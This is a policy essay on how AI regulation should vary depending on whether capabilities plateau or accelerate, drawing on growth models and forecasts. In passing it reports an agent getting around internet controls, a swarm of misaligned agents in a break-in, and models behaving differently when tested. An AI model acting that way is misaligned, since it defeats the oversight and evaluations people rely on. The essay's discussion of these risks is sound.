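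They raise a second difficulty themselves. Resilience, their preferred policy, needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and they write that the American federal government is not known for its competence at these tasks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a complement to restrictions on AI systems.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that permanent nonproliferation would fail, but thinks a temporary delay can be valuable. She distinguishes two possible policy targets. One is the frontier, the best models at any given time, which only a few companies can afford to build. The other is a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a beginner attack a power grid. The first model to reach that level may be extremely expensive,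 but the cost of matching it then falls quickly.

What she calls an "adaptation buffer" begins when experts can clearly forecast a dangerous capability and ends when almost anyone can get it. During that time, governments could stockpile protective equipment, fund vaccines that work against many viruses or help power companies improve their security. Governments can lengthen the buffer by forecasting better or by delaying the release of open-weight models.

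Suppose experts can forecast a hacking ability six months before the first model has it, and open-weight models match it four months later, the short end of AISI's estimate for cyber skills. Hospitals then have ten months to prepare. If they need 24, they are exposed for 14. If a new dangerous ability follows every year, the next period of exposure begins 22 months after the first forecast, before the first period ends in month 24, and the hospitals never catch up. After a plateau, no new periods begin, so the hospitals are safe from known attacks once they finish the preparations already under way.

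Toner doesn't claim that buffers will always be long enough. Several threats could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also excludes the risk that people lose control of AI systems, because society has no experience of adapting to that.

### Why danger can rise after the frontier stops

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown analysed this spread in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. As training becomes more efficient, more people can afford to train a model of a given capability. But the companies with the most computing power can use the same efficiency to build more capable models, so they will usually discover a dangerous capability first, and others will reach it later.

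In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, an interview from early 2025, Amodei estimated that costs were falling roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a capability that first costs $500 million to train would cost about $31 million after two years, $2 million after four and $500,000 after five. Using models has become cheaper too. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* reports that a million tokens cost $37.50 with GPT-4 and $3.44 with GPT-5, released 29 months later. That is a roughly elevenfold drop, and because GPT-5 was also far better, the price of work at GPT-4's level must have fallen further.

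These costs could keep falling after the best models stop improving, but how fast depends on why progress stopped. If developers have run out of data, they may still find cheaper ways to reach the same level. If investors have left, fewer people will be looking for such savings. If costs then fell only 1.5-fold a year, the $500 million model would take 17 years to reach $500,000, instead of five.

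An open-weight release removes most of this delay, since people who download the model don't have to pay to train it. Under a low plateau, open-weight developers would probably catch up with the frontier within a year, because the frontier would no longer be moving. The danger could keep rising after that as criminals learned to use the models and wrote better tools for them. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that governance modelled on nuclear inspections is no longer sufficient, because nobody can supervise models that run on people's own hardware.

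### Rules under each plateau

The table shows how the usefulness of five kinds of policy depends on what levels off.

| Policy | Low plateau | High plateau | Rising capability, slow adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for models above a fixed amount of training computing | Soon miss models as good as today's best | Useful during the climb | Useful if regulators revise the amount |
| Safeguards that depend on tests for dangerous abilities | Seldom needed for new models | Urgent during the climb | Urgent |
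| Duties on firms that use AI | The main tool | Needed before AI takes over whole jobs | Can start with hospitals, banks and power grids |
| Limits on the pace of development | Almost no purpose | Buy time before the dangerous level | Buy time against misuse and accidents at developers |
| Help with training and reorganisation | A main source of further gains | Urgent for displaced workers | Speeds up the benefits |

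Lawmakers often use the amount of computing used to train a model to decide which developers to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10^26. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested.

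A fixed computing threshold becomes outdated, however. Epoch estimated that the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months. If that continues, a capability that takes 10^26 calculations today will take 10^25 in about 27 months and 10^24 in about four and a half years. While the frontier keeps moving, its models will probably stay above the threshold, so the threshold will still identify them. After a low plateau, new models as dangerous as today's best would fall below it. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would have to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to needing less and less uranium for a bomb, until anyone with a large enough plot of land is under scrutiny because of the traces in the soil.

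Duties on developers work quickly because there are few developers, but they don't reach someone running a downloaded model. If capability stopped near today's level, users would make most of the remaining safety decisions, such as whether a hospital should trust an AI diagnosis. Competition policy would also matter more, since a company could no longer overtake its rivals by building a much better model. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ali notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of cloud computing. He suggests using the rules that American lawmakers once applied to railroads, including a ban on discriminating between customers and, if necessary, breaking up companies that own several stages of production.

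The EU has delayed many of its duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions. They were due to start in August 2026. In July 2026, The National Law Review reported that the EU had moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards firms needed were not ready. Under a low plateau, the extra 16 months could produce better standards for systems that will stay in use for years. If capability keeps rising, standards written in 2026 may describe outdated systems by the time they apply. Many more employers will also have built their hiring around AI before the duties begin if adoption in Europe is similar to that in the United States, where the share of firms using AI rose by seven points in eleven months.

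Karnofsky favours "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place before going further if a model reaches a dangerous ability. He compares early versions of these commitments to a start-up's first product, which is released before it is polished and then improved. In August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out GPT-6 Astra reaching the "critical" level of cyber ability in its safety rules, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls.

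These commitments suit an uncertain future because they impose little burden if AI levels off before reaching the dangerous ability. But they depend on good tests, and a company that writes and grades its own tests can set a low standard. Models can also behave differently if they detect a test. A commitment triggered by tests of new models also doesn't cover an old model that becomes dangerous when someone writes better software around it.

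### Pacing

People who expect no early plateau want to slow AI progress deliberately. In July 2026, an open letter by AI company employees raised the idea of pacing, or limiting how fast developers improve their models. That September, Amodei (2026) argued for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on the grounds that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

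Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to show how more dangerous ones might behave. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. In Collingridge's terms, AI was easy to control at that point, but there was too little to learn from it. Amodei believes researchers can learn a great deal from current models and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

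His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* adds that he thinks companies may need limited exemptions from antitrust law to cooperate on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan.

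By then OpenAI had already slowed some of its own work. Axios reported in August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after an agent got around its internet controls, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These pauses followed incidents or failed tests, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume.

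In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law and again rejected a complete stop. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. They could not use a newly trained, much more capable model to help improve its successors for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend this period. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the agency would also set capability thresholds, and that companies could not train or deploy a model beyond them without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers these thresholds to limits on computing but proposes no specific values for them.

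Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Barkha Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

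In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used his group's forecasting model to estimate what these measures would achieve.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

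He estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model, so research always relies on AI that is some weeks out of date. All these figures come from a model in which AI research keeps accelerating. If capability is about to level off, a waiting period delays some useful products and prevents little harm.

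Lifland wants governments to go much further and pause AI research as soon as possible, using the time to seek an international agreement. He thinks it would take many years to make the risks very small, while American companies are generally only 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He also prefers limits on the computing used for AI research, because any rule based on whether a model is safe enough requires contested judgments. Olle Häggström, a critic who wants development to stop, dismisses the 14-day wait as hopelessly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Over the six further generations of Claude he considers, the waits would total only 84 days.

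Other critics object to giving anyone this much control. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, who argues that a single regulator with a kill switch would become the weak point of the whole system. He also expects large companies to write the rules and keep newcomers out. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which answers part of the objection, but a start-up that caught up with the leaders would still face rules written for them. Competitors also have a reason not to wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

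Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether Anthropic's delay matters. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. In October, before its stock market debut, it had also told investors that the delay was a risk to the business. That disclosure makes the delay more likely to be real, but no more likely to be long enough to matter. Evaluators could check such claims with enough access, but thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access the companies promised.

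### A shared measure for limits

Pacing requires some way to measure how far each company has come. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes log-perplexity, which is the average error of a pretrained model when it predicts the next token of text it has not seen:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN)

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. OpenAI reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that produced groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the models' average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He wants companies to agree on a level they won't go below until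 they can monitor AI behaviour better.

A rule based on perplexity would account for more efficient pretraining, which a limit on computing does not, but it would miss much of what happens after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have hardly different scores, despite being released almost three years apart. A regulator who watched only this measure would have seen a plateau during the years when reasoning models transformed what AI could do.

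Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and two others that matter for setting limits. Companies test on different text, so their scores are hard to compare, and nobody knows how much of the error is unavoidable. As models approach that minimum, scores will level off even if small improvements in score bring large gains in ability. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he did not propose a first limit or a date. Publishing the scores is still useful, but a limit would need to combine them with tests of what finished models can do.

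### Measures for any curve

Some policies are worth having whether or not AI levels off. Better security for hospitals, schools and power grids protects them against today's models and against ordinary criminals, though it costs public money and takes skilled staff away from other work. As a rough test, suppose better defences cost $5 billion a year and a major attack would cause $200 billion in damage, the scale Amodei has in mind. The defences would pay for themselves if they reduced the yearly chance of such an attack by 2.5 percentage points, even without counting the smaller attacks they stop.

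Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and Toner includes similar checks among her examples. Screening helps against both a trained biologist with no AI and a beginner with a very good model. But it makes legitimate research slower and more expensive, and a determined buyer may find a supplier in a country that doesn't require it.

Governments could also require developers to report serious incidents and give evaluators access to their internal data. This evidence would let regulators drop unnecessary rules sooner if AI is levelling off and give them more warning if it is accelerating. The main drawback is that companies would have to share confidential information, which Anthropic protected by redacting METR's report. A regulator could review the evidence in confidence, but it would need staff who understood it and rules to stop them from going straight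 to work for the companies they had inspected.

Stricter measures can depend on test results and have fixed review dates, so that governments can tighten or relax them as evidence arrives. Companies would find it harder to plan, and each review would give them another chance to lobby for changes. Reviews shouldn't rely on impressions of a slowdown. Obsolete notes that after GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall and the *New Yorker* wondered whether it would get much better. A government that had closed its testing programme in response would have had none eight months later, when Claude Mythos Preview completed simulated network attacks that no earlier model had managed.

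## Long-run risk when the shape of the curve is unknown

Human extinction, the worst outcome people fear from AI, would be irreversible. Judging such a risk means looking decades or centuries ahead, but METR's measurements of AI only go back to a model from 2019. Several writers have instead turned to the growth of the world economy since prehistory. They fit different curves to this longer record and reach very different conclusions.

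### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) describes two million years of world output as three "modes" of exponential growth. Most of that period has no economic records, so Hanson relied on estimates derived from population size.

| Mode | Time for world output to double | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
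| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 so far |

Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If a fourth mode sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double about every two weeks. Hanson revised this to "days, not years" in a later version. His dates for the next mode depend on what he assumes the modes have in common. If each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings of total output, the next one should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If he counts only the growth of the new part of the economy, the dates are 2067 and 2075.

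The forecast assumes that the next change will resemble earlier ones, but there have been only two, or three counting the earlier growth of animal brains. Hanson tested his approach on data up to 1900. A version with four modes predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The three-mode version, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth. In that version, output doubles every 6.3 years once the industrial mode is fully established. Hanson explained that output was doubling only every 15 years or so because the world was still moving slowly into that mode. Doublings should then have become faster, but the next one, from 2000 to 2019, took 19 years.

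His history does support a weaker conclusion. Growth has sped up enormously at least twice, and a farmer who knew only the previous thousand years of growth would have had no reason to expect the industrial revolution.

### Roodman's curve to infinity

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, replaced the separate modes with a single equation. Leaving out random shocks and depreciation, it has the same form as the equation for fully automated AI research:

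growth rate of y = s × y^B

Here y is world output, s is a constant, and B measures how much a larger economy speeds up its own growth. From estimates of output since 10,000 BC, Roodman found a B of about 0.55. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. The solution is

y(t) = (s × B × (T − t))^(−1/B)

which becomes infinite at the date T. Starting from the doubling of 2000 to 2019, the following ones would take 13 years, 9 years, 6 years and so on, and output would be infinite by about 2060. Roodman's full model gives a median date of 2047, partly because it expects faster growth at today's level of output than the world actually has.

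Roodman treats the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model no longer applies. The usual explanation for the acceleration is that a larger economy supports more people, who have more ideas that everyone can use. The link between economic growth and population growth has weakened. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They evidently meant the date as a joke, and population soon fell behind the curve. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's account for general readers, notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, as people stopped using higher incomes to raise more children.

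In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Tom Davidson argues that growth could accelerate again if higher output led to a larger population, as it once did. AI workers could substitute for the extra people, as in Epoch AI's GATE model, but only if they can do the same work.

In Roodman's own tests, most observations of world output fall close to the middle of the range the equation predicts, but growth has fallen increasingly behind the prediction since 1960. The equation fails completely when applied to output per person, because the typical simulated economy becomes infinite before 6600 BC. In another simulation, where growth uses up natural resources, output soars and then drops to zero. Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. The data support this conclusion much better than they support any date for output becoming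 infinite.

Recent data can also suggest a slowdown. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that productivity tends to rise by equal amounts, not equal percentages, so its growth rate gradually falls. Although 120 years of steady growth give no reason to expect another acceleration, Davidson argued earlier, in Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, that they are too few to rule one out.

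### Karnofsky's limit

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky argues, without fitting a curve, that the economy can't keep growing by 2% a year for another 8,200 years. At that rate it would double every 35 years and end up about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and people couldn't get beyond it in that time even at the speed of light, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Karnofsky concludes that growth must eventually slow, accelerate until it reaches its limits, or end in a collapse.

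*More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* reports some readers' objection that people could keep finding better uses for the same material. The objection is good for the next two centuries, over which 2% annual growth would make the economy about 50 times as large, but much less convincing for growth by a factor of 10^70.

A reply called *This Can Go On* points out that slower growth could last far longer. Even if an economy of today's size needed as many atoms as there are in all living human bodies, growth of 0.17% a year could continue for 25,000 years. At that rate, output would double about every 400 years, too slowly for most people to notice.

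Karnofsky's argument shows that today's growth rate is temporary, but not that it will change soon. At 2% a year, the economy would reach the growth limit in 8,200 years. If AI made the economy double every year, it would reach the limit within about 250 years.

### Modis's S-curves

By contrast, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that natural growth which looks exponential always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. An exponential is 15% above the matching logistic curve when the logistic has reached 13% of its ceiling, so a trend that still looks exponential should have at least a sevenfold rise ahead of it. From the histories of American oil production, computer chips and world population, Modis estimates that at most about a 14-fold rise remains once growth begins to have a serious impact on society. He considers that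 too little for the runaway change predicted by the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

The upper figure is less reliable because a trend at 1% of its ceiling looks just as exponential as one at 10%. Modis's own population curves show how uncertain a ceiling can be. The curve he fitted to data since 1900 levels off at no more than about 10 billion people, while the one he fitted to data since the time of Christ levels off at 1.75 trillion, with an error of up to 75% either way.

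His forecasts have a mixed record. He fitted a curve to American AIDS deaths up to 1988 and correctly predicted that they would level off in the mid-1990s at a little over 2% of all deaths. But he wrote that internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72% of the population, and would stop at 33% outside America and the European Union. More than 90% of Americans now use the internet, as do about two-thirds of people worldwide.

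Modis also lists the great milestones of history, from fire to AI, and fits a curve to their timing. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he notes that an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that he has seen none. His logistic curve put the next one around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances that included AI. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts AI as a milestone already reached and puts the next comparable one at about 2050. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), Modis still expects novelty to slow soon. The result depends on which events he counts. If the list included the smartphone and the first deep neural networks, milestones might still appear to be arriving at an increasing rate.

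### State risk and transition risk

The long record fits both a coming slowdown and a coming explosion, so a risk assessment has to allow for both. The two paths carry different kinds of risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. By the EA Forum's definitions, a state risk comes from being in a particular condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts, while a transition risk comes from the change to a new condition. An asteroid strike is a state risk, since one is more likely in the next thousand years than in the next ten. Building the first AI system that people can't control is a transition risk.

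If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is h, the chance of at least one in n years is

1 − (1 − h)^n

A danger with a 0.1% chance of occurring each year has a 1% chance of occurring within a decade, 9.5% within a century and 63% within a thousand years. A plateau in AI capability lowers the transition risk, because developers stop building systems with new and untested abilities. But it can raise the total state risk if more capable AI would have helped end some other danger, such as natural pandemics.

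Suppose advanced AI would cut the yearly state risk of disaster from 0.1% to 0.02%, but building it carries a one-time transition risk. Over a century, building it at once is safer than never building it only if the transition risk is below 7.7%. Over a thousand years, the limit is 55%. Someone who cares about the distant future therefore has a stronger reason to want the transition eventually, though not necessarily soon. Waiting ten years adds only about 0.8 percentage points of state risk, so the wait would be worthwhile if the extra research done in that time reduced the transition risk from 5% to 4%.

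These figures assume the hazard stays constant during a plateau. If society used the time to improve its defences and the hazard fell by 3% a year, the total risk over a century would be about 3% instead of 9.5%. If cheap and dangerous models kept spreading, the hazard could rise.

### Averaging over the curves

When the shape of the curve is unknown, forecasters can estimate the risk on each path and weight it by how likely the path is. The numbers in this table are invented and represent the chance of a catastrophe within ten years. The 1% for a plateau is a yearly hazard of 0.1% accumulated over that period.

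| Path of AI capability | Risk on that path (%) | Weight A (%) | Adds to total (points) | Weight B (%) | Adds to total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 1 | 30 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Steady growth | 5 | 50 | 2.5 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Runaway growth | 20 | 20 | 4.0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Total | | 100 | 6.8 | 100 | 4.1 |

Doubling the probability assigned to a plateau lowers the total risk by less than half. Runaway growth contributes about half of the total even at a probability of only 10%. If the remaining probability stays divided three to one between steady and runaway growth, a plateau accounts for half of the risk only when its probability reaches about 90%. Someone who thinks a plateau is more likely than not should therefore still worry mostly about steady or runaway growth.

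This conclusion depends as much on the 20% risk assumed for runaway growth as on the weights. If that risk were only 2%, the total risk under weight A would be 3.2%, most of it from steady growth.

### Whether such numbers mean anything

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the use of such estimates. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have records of past impacts and well-tested physics. There is no record of past extinctions by AI and no accepted theory for calculating the probability of one, so the estimates rest on personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that putting a number on speculation makes it look like evidence. By their standard, a government that quoted the table's 6.8% as a measurement would be misleading the public.

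One reply is that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be sure that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or would do more harm than good. A government that decides not to prepare has also implicitly judged the odds.

Forecasters can also ask narrower questions whose answers they can later check. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other questions. Participants estimated how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. If that condition is met, forecasters can compare predictions like these with what happened, but they still won't know how likely a faster pace is to end in catastrophe.

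### The weights that experts give

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a large panel of AI experts. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports their predictions of how the panel would describe the AI of 2030. On average, the experts expected 23% of panelists to say the world was closest to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks, 28% to choose a "slow" scenario, and the remaining 49% to choose the one in between. These figures are predictions of how people will vote, not probabilities of the scenarios, so they are not estimates of weight A. The slow scenario also includes further progress, and panelists who expect a complete halt can only choose it as the nearest match.

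The panel's longer forecasts are more relevant to the chance of a lasting plateau. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defines this as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The remaining 20% is roughly the chance that AI stays below that level all century. If artificial general intelligence does arrive, the experts' median date is 2050, more than two decades after the AI Futures forecasters expect superhuman AI researchers.

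*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts were far milder than the warnings from the heads of AI companies. About half of the variation in the answers came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. An average therefore hides the fact that some experts would fill in the table above very differently from others.

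Official studies mostly describe scenarios. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) set out four for the OECD, ranging from stalled to accelerated progress. They consider all four plausible, but a government can't infer from that how much weight to give each. Pathak (2026), in *Growth trajectory of AI is highly uncertain through 2030*, reports that the experts who took part had little confidence in their own predictions. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the study also contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, so agreement between the study and that report shouldn't count as independent evidence.

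The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives less weight to a plateau, listing as a key finding that AI capabilities will continue to increase. Its five scenarios run from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off", in which progress accelerates and AI systems with the wrong goals pose severe risks. GO-Science, the office that produced the scenarios, states that they are not government policy.

### The cost of each mistake

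A government that prepares for a jump that never comes wastes money and delays useful products. It may also give an agency or a few large companies powers that are hard to take back. People who expect runaway growth can also make serious mistakes. A student might abandon an accounting degree, or a government might put off pension reform because it expects AI to make everyone rich.

Planning for a plateau that doesn't hold can be much worse, because some of the damage may be permanent. This mistake is also easy to make during a real plateau. If there is a 5% chance each year that a new method restarts progress, a plateau has only a 60% chance of lasting ten years.

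Choosing between these mistakes often doesn't require an exact probability. The next table also uses invented numbers. Cheap preparation might mean better hospital security and regular tests of new models, and costly preparation might mean a long halt to frontier development.

| Choice | Loss if AI levels off | Loss if capability jumps |
|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0 | 100 |
| Cheap preparation | 2 | 60 |
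| Costly preparation | 20 | 30 |

Cheap preparation has a lower expected loss than none once the chance of a jump is above about 5%, and costly preparation becomes the best choice only above about 38%. Two advisers who put the chance at 10% and 30% should therefore both recommend cheap preparation, even though they disagree about the future of AI. This supports taking measures that help whatever the shape of the curve.

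The method is unreliable when the possible loss is extreme. Suppose a jump could cause extinction, and someone multiplies the losses in the last column by 10,000. Costly preparation then becomes the best choice whenever the chance of a jump is above 0.006%. Nobody can tell a chance of 0.006% from one ten times smaller, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest here, where the calculation would justify the most drastic policies.
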